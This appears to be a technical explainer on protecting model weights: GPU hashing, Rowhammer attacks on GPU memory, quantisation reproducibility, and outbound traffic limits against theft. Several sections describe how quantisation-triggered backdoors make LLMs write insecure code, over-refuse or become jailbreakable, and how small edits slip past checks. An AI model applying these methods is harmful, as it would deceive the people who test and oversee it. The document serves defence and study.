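The publisher and the user have to choose the same layout. The coalesced layout lets a block run from one tensor into the next, while the in-place layout starts a new block at each tensor, so the two usually produce different roots for the same weights.

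Sentry's check comes too late to stop a malicious pickle file, which runs its code during loading. It also covers only the tensors, so the chat template, the tokenizer and any Python code in the repository need a separate check.

### Sentry's results

Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. For comparison, they hashed the same models with Python's standard hashing library on a 64-core AMD processor. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function.

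The in-place layout was usually the fastest. Its speed ranged from 11 times that of the CPU, for the smaller GPT2 with SHA-256, to 269 times, for GPT2-XL with SHA3. Across all models and layouts, SHA-256 ran 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the A6000 as on the CPU.

SHA-256 gains least from the GPU because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions that already compute it quickly. The figure of 269 therefore reflects how slowly a CPU computes SHA3 as much as how fast the GPU is.

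The comparison also favours the GPU because Python's library hashes a file sequentially on one core, leaving the other 63 mostly idle. Part of the speedup comes from using a hash tree, which a CPU can also do. A fairer test would build the same tree on all 64 CPU cores, and with SHA-256 the gap might then be small.

Sentry's tests used models that were small by 2026 standards. Four of the five had fewer than 150 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has over 1,700 times as many parameters as the fifth, GPT2-XL. Each tested model fitted on one GPU, but Kimi K3 would need at least 33 GPUs with 48 GB each. Servers often split a single tensor across several GPUs, a case Sentry's tests don't cover. The publisher's tree would then have to match the way each user divides the model.

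The method works on different hardware, with an A6000, a V100, an A30 and an A100 all producing identical digests. The A100, a data-centre GPU, did best on GPT2-XL, at 52.4 times the CPU's speed with SHA-256 and the in-place layout.

### How long 100 GB takes on a CPU

Spoczynski and Melara write that checking a 100 GB model with SHA-256 on a CPU can take several minutes. That looks too long for a current processor, and it conflicts with another of their estimates. They expect a CPU to need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, or 500 TB in total. That implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, at which 100 GB would take 36 to 72 seconds.

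The 26 seconds the CPU took for GPT2-XL works out to a slower speed, between 0.25 and 0.33 GB per second, presumably with SHA3. The speed is a range because the model's size is uncertain. Gan and Ghodsi list it as 8,623 MB, but 1.61 billion parameters at 4 bytes each come to only 6.4 GB. All five sizes in their list are slightly above a power of two, so they probably include padding.

| Method | Speed | Time for 100 GB |
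| --- | --- | --- |
| CPU, slowest hash function in Sentry's tests | 0.25–0.33 GB/s | 5–7 min |
| One CPU core, SHA-256 without special instructions | about 0.5 GB/s | 3 min 20 s |
| CPU, SHA-256, implied by Intel's estimate for 10,000 models | 1.4–2.8 GB/s | 36–72 s |
| One recent CPU core, SHA-256 with special instructions | about 2 GB/s | 50 s |
| A6000 GPU, in-place layout, SHA3 | 67–89 GB/s | 1.1–1.5 s |

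The two single-core speeds are typical values, not results from either project. The last row assumes the 26 seconds was for SHA3 and that the time grows in proportion to the model's size. A 100 GB model wouldn't fit on an A6000, so the row is only a guide to what similar hardware might achieve.

The estimate of "several minutes" is therefore right for older processors and slower hash functions. A recent CPU needs about a minute on one core, and less if it uses tree hashing across several cores.

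Storage then becomes the limit. A solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second needs about 14 seconds to read 100 GB, and four CPU cores hashing 2 GB per second each can keep up with it. A server with one such drive would gain little from hashing on the GPU. The GPU helps more when many drives feed the server at once or when the data bypasses the CPU.

Linux's fs-verity feature does something similar without a GPU. It keeps a hash tree for a read-only file and checks each block when a program reads it from the disk. This leaves no time for the file to be changed between being checked and being read, but the data could still be changed between main memory and the GPU.

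### Intel's proposal

Spoczynski and Melara want to protect the check itself, because someone who controls the server's operating system can make a checking program report success for any model. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) reduce this risk by isolating a virtual machine from the rest of the server. They also support attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of what software is running.

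TDX protects the CPU's side of the work. A planned extension, TDX Connect, would add the GPU and the connection to it. The proposal separates what works now from what has to wait:

| Feature | Current hardware | With TDX Connect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashing on the GPU | Yes | Yes |
| Faster checks | Yes | Yes |
| Use from PyTorch | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware evidence that the check ran properly | No | Yes |
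| Protection against tampering with the check | No | Yes |

The stronger security claims therefore depend on hardware that Spoczynski and Melara say is still to come. They have written hashing code for Intel GPUs and say it cuts a 100 GB check from minutes to seconds, but those figures are too vague to compare with Sentry's timings.

They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can't include moving the data to the GPU, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte over the 32 GB per second connection they describe. Their figure of seconds for a terabyte is a theoretical limit based on the speed of GPU memory.

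The design is meant to eliminate the gap between checking a model and using it, but some of the published code leaves that gap open. The sample PyTorch loader reads the model file, sends the contents to the GPU for hashing, and then reads the file again to load the model into main memory. If an attacker replaces the file between the two reads, the program loads the altered model without having hashed it.

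The sample also records the model as verified as soon as it has computed a digest. It compares that digest with a signature only if the user supplies the signers' keys, so without those keys it records any readable file as verified.

A similar problem arises with models larger than the GPU's memory. The proposed method loads and hashes one piece at a time, freeing the memory before it loads the next. By the time the server has computed the root hash, the GPU no longer holds the earlier pieces, so the server has to load them again. It could compare each piece with its signed digest on the second load, but the published procedure doesn't include this check.

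### Flipping bits in GPU memory

A check during loading cannot detect later changes. Since 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that one program can change another program's data in GPU memory without permission to write to it.

They used Rowhammer, an attack long known from ordinary computer memory. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row many thousands of times in quick succession disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If this happens often enough before the chip refreshes those rows, some of their bits flip.

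Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that error correction is off. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker hammers their own memory until they find a bit that flips.
2. They release the piece of memory with that bit, and the memory manager gives it to the victim's program, which stores weights there.
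3. They hammer the nearby rows, which they still control, and the bit flips in the victim's weights.

The team found only eight such bits in the four memory banks it tested, but a single one was enough to ruin a model. Changing the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the later layers.

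A year later, Lin, Yan and colleagues got the same result in *GPUBreach* (2026) without changing any weights. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. This gave them access to all the GPU's memory. They then disabled one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices.

Both teams tested the same five image-recognition models:

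| Model | Normal accuracy | One bit flipped in the weights | One instruction changed in cuBLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The models choose between 1,000 kinds of object, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. The figures for flipped weights are the worst result from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. The attacker needed far fewer, since the average drop in accuracy passed 99% of the original after eight attempts. The position of the flipped bit mattered much more than the number of attempts. Two other flips, in less important bits, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and none of the flips hit the critical bit in 32-bit weights.

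An operator would soon notice a model that only guesses, and reloading it would restore the weights. A subtler change could last longer. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite other work that used bit flips to jailbreak language models, or make them ignore their safety training.

Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would reveal a flipped bit. At the speed estimated for the A6000, checking a 35 GB model would take about half a second, so doing it once a minute would use less than 1% of the GPU's time. Intel's proposal includes a command for repeated checks, and its example runs them every 30 seconds.

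Repeated checks would miss the attack on cuBLAS because it leaves the weights unchanged. The altered code changed the models' running time by less than 7%, and users normally can't inspect the code in GPU memory. An operator could look for the altered code by regularly running a few test inputs with known answers. An attacker with full access to GPU memory might also alter the program that does the hashing.

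### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits to detect and correct errors. On the A6000, one extra byte appears to protect every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the memory flips a fourth bit and treats the wrong data as correct.

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure ECC was on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, which flipped one bit at a time. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's tests. These overheads are modest, but the GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

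Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated ECC with a stronger attack, *GPUThor*. The memory chip has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers evade it by also opening decoy rows. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened the decoys about as often as the rows that did the damage, whereas GPUThor opens the damaging rows more often. With ECC off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

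With so many flips, some fall close together. In four banks with ECC on, the team produced 94 errors that the memory could detect but not correct, and one that it failed to detect. One of these detected errors shuts down every program on the GPU and forces a reset, so an attacker could crash the card about once an hour. Programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and the team used that time to gain root access to the computer. With that access, an attacker could alter the weights in memory, the files on disk and the program that checks them.

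NVIDIA responded with new guidance, which The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates to 21 August 2026. In a summary for its members, OSG (2026), a US network for shared research computing, says NVIDIA advises operators to keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also advises them to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to turn on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach.

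According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host computer. Lin and colleagues found that their method using detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, but the one undetected error gave them root access even with it on.

| Change | Check after download | Check in GPU memory at loading | Repeated hashing of weights in GPU memory | ECC memory |
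| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits the file on disk before loading | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| One bit flips in the loaded weights | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Corrects it |
| Three bits flip within one ECC group of weights | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Can miss it |
| An attacker rewrites library code in GPU memory | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but can block the bit flips that gave access |

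GPUThor worked on only four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of which use GDDR6 memory. It caused no bit flips on the other cards tested, including newer ones and the A30, which uses the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. GPUHammer had also failed on the A100. The largest models mostly run on data-centre cards, where nobody has yet shown this attack, although a better hammering pattern might work.

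All three attacks also require the attacker to run their own code on the victim's GPU. An operator who rents a whole machine and runs only trusted programs on it avoids most of the risk. On a shared GPU, the count of corrected errors can give an early warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the count largely stops rising after a few thousand errors.

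## Quantised copies that no longer match the signed original

Digests and signatures protect the files a developer published, but many people never run those files. A large model at 16 bits per parameter doesn't fit in a typical home computer's memory, so they download a 4-bit copy about a quarter of the size. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that the most popular family of GGUF formats includes over 70,000 shared models, with more than 100 million downloads.

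Some developers make these copies themselves. IBM, for example, converts its Granite models to GGUF with public build scripts. But registry operators and volunteers make many of the others, according to *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026). It can be hard to tell where a copy came from. Patodiya found the same quantised Phi-3.5-mini weights in Ollama's library and in three Hugging Face repositories, so comparing two of these sources would not have shown whether the conversion was sound.

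### How quantising changes the digest

Suppose a format stores four weights as 4-bit whole numbers, from −8 to 7, together with one scale factor. The largest weight is 0.70, so the program sets the scale to 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored code | Weight when the model runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
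| −0.49 | −4.9 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |

The original weights take up 8 bytes at 16 bits each. The quantised copy takes up 4 bytes, 2 for the codes and 2 for the scale. Real formats save more by sharing a scale among more weights. With 32 weights per scale, 64 bytes shrink to 18.

The two versions hold nearly the same weights but consist of different bytes, so their digests are unrelated. The developer's signed manifest lists only the original's digest, which can't be used to calculate the copy's. The user can't reverse the rounding either, because a code of 2 could have come from 0.17, 0.21 or 0.24. To check whether a copy came from the signed original, someone has to quantise the original again and compare the results, which works only if the conversion produces the same bytes each time.

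### Whether anyone can repeat a conversion

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild exactly. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. They picked one file from each of the remaining 198, preferably in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, and searched its header and the repository's page for four things:

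- the full-precision weights
- the release of the program that quantised them
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

An importance matrix, or imatrix, contains statistics from running the model on sample text. The quantisation program uses them to give more weight to the rounding errors that matter most.

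None of the 198 repositories supplied everything on the list. The weights and any imatrix were available for up to 148 of them (74.7%). Only 19 pages gave the exact release of llama.cpp, and none gave the compiler or processor.

The score of zero is partly a product of the test, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Their attempts to rebuild actual files are more informative. They used four Qwen repositories from the sample and one Granite repository, all from a volunteer publisher called bartowski, who discloses more than most. They started from the publisher's own full-precision weights and imatrix and used the release of llama.cpp named on the page. On a computer with an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers, they got these results for Q4_K_M:

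| Model | Tensors that matched, using the page alone | Tensors that matched, with the exact recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 |

The recipe lists the format of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" is a standard mix that gives most tensors 4 bits and some more, but the publisher had changed the mix for the first four models without saying so on the models' pages. So Liu and Tsai read the actual formats from the header of the file they were checking. This is safe enough because a dishonest publisher could choose an unusual recipe but could not use it to hide weights that the original would not produce.

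Liu and Tsai also rebuilt the 8-bit versions of all five models on the x86 computer. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B was the only failure. It came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine that builds it. They tried six setups but did not find the one the publisher had used.

Patodiya's work also suggests that the figure of zero understates how many files are reproducible. She rebuilt five files from Ollama's library using the developers' original weights, and every tensor matched, although neither the library's pages nor the files gave the quantisation recipe.

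### Why two honest conversions can differ

For each block of weights, llama.cpp tries several scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can decide which one it keeps. Some programs calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. If the rounding difference changes the chosen scale, the codes in that block may change too.

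The compiler decides whether the program uses the one-step method. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt Qwen3.5-0.8B on an Apple computer with default settings, only 193 of 335 tensors matched, even with the right recipe. With the one-step method off, all 335 matched. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an Apple and a Linux machine produced different files in three of four formats by default, but identical files in all four with that method off.

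The change has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A contributor proposed the new setting to llama.cpp's developers in July 2026, but they had not adopted it by September.

It does not make every file identical on both kinds of machine. Two 8-bit Qwen files still differed in one tensor each because the processors stored blocks of zeros with different codes. The codes represent the same weights, but any difference in bytes makes a digest comparison fail.

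The publisher also has to supply the imatrix. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The median difference was only about 0.0055%, but using the new imatrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised file.

### Why a near match is not enough

If honest conversions can differ slightly, a user might accept any copy close to their own rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide this way. In a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, about 2 million randomly placed changes of one rounding step each stayed within the differences they had measured between honest builds.

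Random changes probably do little harm, but an attacker can choose what to change. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the edit. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

They also considered rebuilding only a random sample of the file. If an attacker altered m of its N blocks and a checker rebuilds k blocks, the chance of detecting the change is about:

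1 − e^(−km/N)

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a checker would have to rebuild about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the model, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker altered only one, the checker would have to rebuild 95% of the model for the same chance, so it makes more sense to rebuild the whole file and compare digests.

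Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, including the digests of the original weights and imatrix, the recipe and the build environment. Other people could repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so most users would not have to repeat it themselves. The proposal depends on llama.cpp producing the same bytes on different machines, so Liu and Tsai want its developers to make the new compiler setting the default. Their tests covered only llama.cpp, which quantises on the CPU. Methods that run on a GPU may be harder to repeat.

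### Faithful copies that do not work

A copy can match an honest conversion exactly and still be useless. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven (2.3%) that were non-functional. Six of them solved none of the 164 problems in a standard coding test, and the seventh solved six. All seven were small models quantised to about 2 or 3 bits per weight. They included the five files she had rebuilt, which shows that the conversion had ruined those five, not later corruption.

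Four of the five files were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Adding an imatrix to the 2-bit conversion raised the model's score from 0 to as many as 113 of the 164 problems. The same recipe without an imatrix worked on the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the recipe alone is not enough to predict which copies will fail. Ollama's library was still serving all five, unchanged, two months after Patodiya first tested them.

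### Models that become harmful when quantised

Rounding also lets an attacker hide harmful behaviour in the original. In the 4-bit example, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 gets the code 2, as long as the scale stays at 0.1. An attacker can therefore change a weight from 0.17 to 0.24 without affecting the quantised model, and a large model has billions of weights that can be adjusted in this way.

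An attacker can first train a model to behave badly and calculate its quantised weights. They then train it to behave well again, but keep each weight within the range that rounds to the same quantised value. The published model passes its tests. When someone quantises it, even in good faith, the rounding removes the changes made by the second round of training and the bad behaviour returns.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a language model can behave normally at full precision but maliciously once it is quantised with simple rounding methods. The attack relies on knowing the range within which each weight can change without altering its quantised value. The GGUF formats in *Mind the Gap* are harder to attack, because llama.cpp's search for the best scale makes these ranges depend on all the weights in a block. *Mind the Gap* found that the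 attack doesn't need the exact ranges, and that narrower ones that usually preserve the quantised values are enough.

The team attacked three models with up to 8 billion parameters and tried to make the quantised versions write insecure code, refuse harmless requests or mention McDonald's. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after quantising:

| Format attacked | Code without detected security flaws | Harmless requests refused | Answers mentioning McDonald's |
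| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Q2_K | 100% → 19.9% | 1.5% → 29.3% | 0.7% → 48.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 100% → 13.5% | 1.7% → 25.3% | 0.6% → 78.1% |
| Q4_K_M | 99.9% → 20.0% | 1.4% → 24.2% | 0.6% → 86.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 99.7% → 17.9% | 1.5% → 21.7% | 0.7% → 84.6% |
| Q6_K | 100% → 19.0% | 1.6% → 25.9% | 0.7% → 80.5% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so it would have looked like the better choice in a security test. Its general abilities also survived quantising. In the code attack on Q4_K_M, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%. The team also made one model that misbehaved in nine formats, so an attacker would not need to know which format people would use.

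In another test, quantising an attacked Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 8.0% to 93.7%. The attack worked less well on some methods outside GGUF. With GPTQ, which uses sample text to guide the rounding, the share of code that was secure fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but only 1.1% of answers mentioned McDonald's. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published attack on a model with half a billion parameters and could not get it to work, so adapting it may take some skill.

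*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) strengthens both rounds of training used in earlier attacks.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reports tests in which a quantised Gemma 2 model attacked this way refused every harmless request, compared with about 11% under the 2024 method.

*Widening the Gap* instead adds a few very large weights. In the 4-bit example, a weight of 7.0 in the block would raise the scale from 0.1 to 1.0. The weights 0.21, −0.49 and 0.08 would then all round to zero. An attacker who chooses which weights become zero can change the model's behaviour without predicting the exact ranges.

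### Defences against these attacks

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising can push them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. For example, noise of 0.02 moves a weight from 0.24 to 0.26, which changes its code from 2 to 3. In the *Mind the Gap* tests, this restored the security of the quantised models, but the right amount of noise differed between models by a factor of ten. Too much noise makes the model worse, and a user who doesn't know whether there is an attack can't easily tell when there is too little.

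Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, uses the full-precision model as a guide. It runs 50 ordinary prompts through the quantised model and measures how much quantising has changed the output of each part. It then stores a small correction for the largest changes. The user does not need to know what the attack does.

In the attack with very large weights, the quantised models misbehaved in 68.2% of tests without a defence and 58.7% with noise. QuantGuard, an earlier defence that adjusts the rounding, left the rate at 69.4%. ReQOR reduced it to 6.9% with a small correction and 0.3% with a full one. In the main tests, the small correction increased the average size of the quantised models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the full one to 4.90 GiB.

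These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Seo and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade ReQOR. The defence also needs the full-precision weights, so someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file cannot use it.

Another drawback of noise and adjusted rounding is that they change the quantised bytes, so the file no longer matches a standard conversion. ReQOR stores its correction separately, so its quantised weights should still be comparable with that conversion.

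### What users can do

The safest way to avoid a dishonest converter is to download the original, verify its signature and quantise it locally. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this means downloading 140 GB instead of 35 GB and having 175 GB of disk space to hold both versions. Local quantising does not protect against an attack planted in the original that quantising activates.

Relying on the converter's signature takes much less work, because the user only has to download and hash the quantised file. The signature identifies who made the file, but a dishonest converter can still sign an altered copy. This option makes most sense when the developer also made the quantised copy, because the user then only has to trust one party.

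A signed record of the conversion links a quantised copy to a particular original. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individually submitted Internet-Draft, proposes a format for such records. Each record contains digests of the original, the quantised file and the quantising program, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Software can reject copies with unusually large errors.

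The record takes up little space. Its signature does not prove that it is true, but if it is false, users have evidence against the converter who signed it. Liu and Tsai point out that the draft does not require the imatrix or a description of the build environment, so an outsider may be unable to repeat the conversion. Small, carefully placed edits could stay within the error limits. The limits may also miss attacks planted in the original, because the basic *Mind the Gap* method moves weights closer to their quantised values, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

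Of these checks, only repeating the conversion and comparing digests can expose a dishonest converter without relying on the converter's word. This check requires both the original and the quantised file, and the converter must have disclosed enough for an exact rebuild. One person could do the work and publish the result, but everyone else would then have to trust that person. A mismatch does not prove tampering unless the build environment is known.

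| Option | Download for a 70-billion-parameter model | Copy altered by the converter | Attack planted in the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantise locally | 140 GB | Avoids it | Activates it |
| Check the converter's signature | 35 GB | Misses it if the converter is dishonest | Misses it |
| Require a signed conversion record | 35 GB and a small record | Misses it if the record is false | Misses it |
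| Repeat the conversion and compare | 175 GB, or 35 GB if someone else has done it | Detects it | Misses it |

Users should test the quantised copy as well as the original. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes how an attack can succeed when an organisation tests a model at full precision before quantising it. Repeating the same tests on the quantised copy can reveal the attack, but only if they cover the behaviour it causes. A few ordinary questions would probably expose a model that mentions McDonald's in most answers. Insecure code is harder to notice without a tool that looks for security flaws, and a user could mistake frequent refusals for ordinary damage from quantising.

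Patodiya's test for broken copies uses 15 programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer GPU. A registry could run it on every low-bit file before publishing it. The test would have caught all seven broken files in Ollama's library, but a model that writes working code with security holes could still pass.

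## Anthropic's outbound traffic limits: size as an obstacle to theft

Digests and signatures cannot detect the theft of a model, because copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. The owner also cannot undo a theft by restoring a clean file, as they could if the file had been altered.

Theft only matters for models whose developers keep the weights private. Users of such a model send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but never the weights themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They used the models, including one of the most capable, outside their assigned work, but took no weights. Anthropic ended their access by closing the flaw.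 If they had taken the weights, they could have kept running the model on other machines, without Anthropic's filters or monitoring.

### Transfer time as a defence

Large model weights are harder to steal because transferring them is slow and conspicuous. Limiting outgoing data makes the transfer even slower.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB model | The same model at a quarter of the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
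| 1 gigabit per second | 2 h 13 min | 33 min |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 71 years |

The last column matters because a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is usually still useful. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, therefore advises developers to assume 4-bit weights when they set a limit. It recommends a further margin, so that they treat the model as at most a tenth of its size in memory. One reason is that part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND gives the example of a quarter of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.

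The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes. If that takes D seconds and the weights take up S bits, the limit has to be below S/D bits per second. For a 1 TB model and a security team that needs three days, the limit is about 31 megabits per second, or about 3 with RAND's tenfold margin.

### The controls Anthropic announced in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outbound bandwidth, which are among more than 100 new security controls. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

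Anthropic regarded many of its other controls as established practice, but called the outbound traffic limits experimental and its own version "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, which implies that the limits were not yet that low. The report gives neither the permitted rate nor the time Anthropic needs to detect a transfer, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the limits provided.

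Anthropic said in its announcement that introducing the limits also helped it detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

A separate control restricts who can reach the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

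### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers a system could probably withstand. It listed example measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers | Where the weights are and who can reach them | Example of an outbound limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and a log | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Only on servers, with all copies monitored | None |
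| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central locations, with no direct reading of the weights | 1% of the weights' size per year, on machines where staff run their own code |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Separate, protected machines with very simple connections | 5% per year across all connections, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Strict limits on any transfer out |

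Most of these measures aim to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. At SL3, even authorised staff can only use an interface that makes copying difficult, such as one that accepts and returns text. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a machine with capped output, or work in a room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out.

In RAND's example, a capped machine can return 400 KB per hour. That is 3.5 GB per year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. It is also about 890 bits per second, nine times as fast as RAND thinks a person can read, so the cap should barely affect someone studying test results.

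In another example, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB per month, with at most 50 accounts. This is harder to reconcile with the 1% limit, because one quota comes to 12 GB per year, or 1.2% of a 1 TB model, and fifty come to 600 GB. A developer that uses quotas therefore needs a cap on the total as well.

The 5% limit at SL4 covers every network connection, including the one that delivers answers to customers, so it is stricter than it looks next to the SL3 limit. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls the software cannot raise it. For a 1 TB model, the limit is 50 GB per year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second.

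### Why one model exists in many copies

An outbound traffic limit protects only the copies of the weights stored behind it. RAND points out that thieves can steal a less secure copy, however well the developer protects the others.

A popular model is stored in many copies because each group of GPUs can handle only so many requests at once, and every group holds the complete weights in memory. A hypothetical service with 500 groups would have 500 copies in memory alone. Services also keep copies on storage near the GPUs, because fetching 1 TB over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection would add more than two hours to a restart. Researchers need the weights for experiments and further training. Backups protect a file that is very expensive to replace, and RAND quotes an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Cloud companies that sell access to a model may also run it in their own data centres.

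Loading those 500 groups moves 500 TB, so the network inside a data centre has to be fast. The strict limit therefore belongs at the boundary of the secure environment. A full copy sometimes has to cross that boundary for a legitimate reason, such as when the developer opens a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its own controls.

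RAND counts one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so limiting their own outgoing traffic would not have prevented the leaks.

### Telling a theft from ordinary traffic

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits, whose effects may vary by system. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

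A researcher reading results needs very little bandwidth, but a public service sends text to many people at once. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about 4 bytes, so the SL4 example of 12.7 kilobits per second carries about 400 tokens per second. If each answer arrives at 50 tokens per second, the system can serve eight people at a time.

A busy service needs a much higher limit. One that produces a million tokens per second sends out 32 megabits per second, or 1 TB in just under three days. With that much legitimate traffic, volume alone may not reveal a theft.

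*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests making the legitimate traffic smaller. Text is generally much easier to compress than weights, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a stricter limit without sending fewer of them. The paper also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which sends it short questions and then writes the full text for the user. Ten yes-or-no answers take 10 bits, so the SL4 limit would allow more than 1,200 such exchanges per second. However, users would get text written by the weaker model, which may not make full use of the stronger one's abilities.

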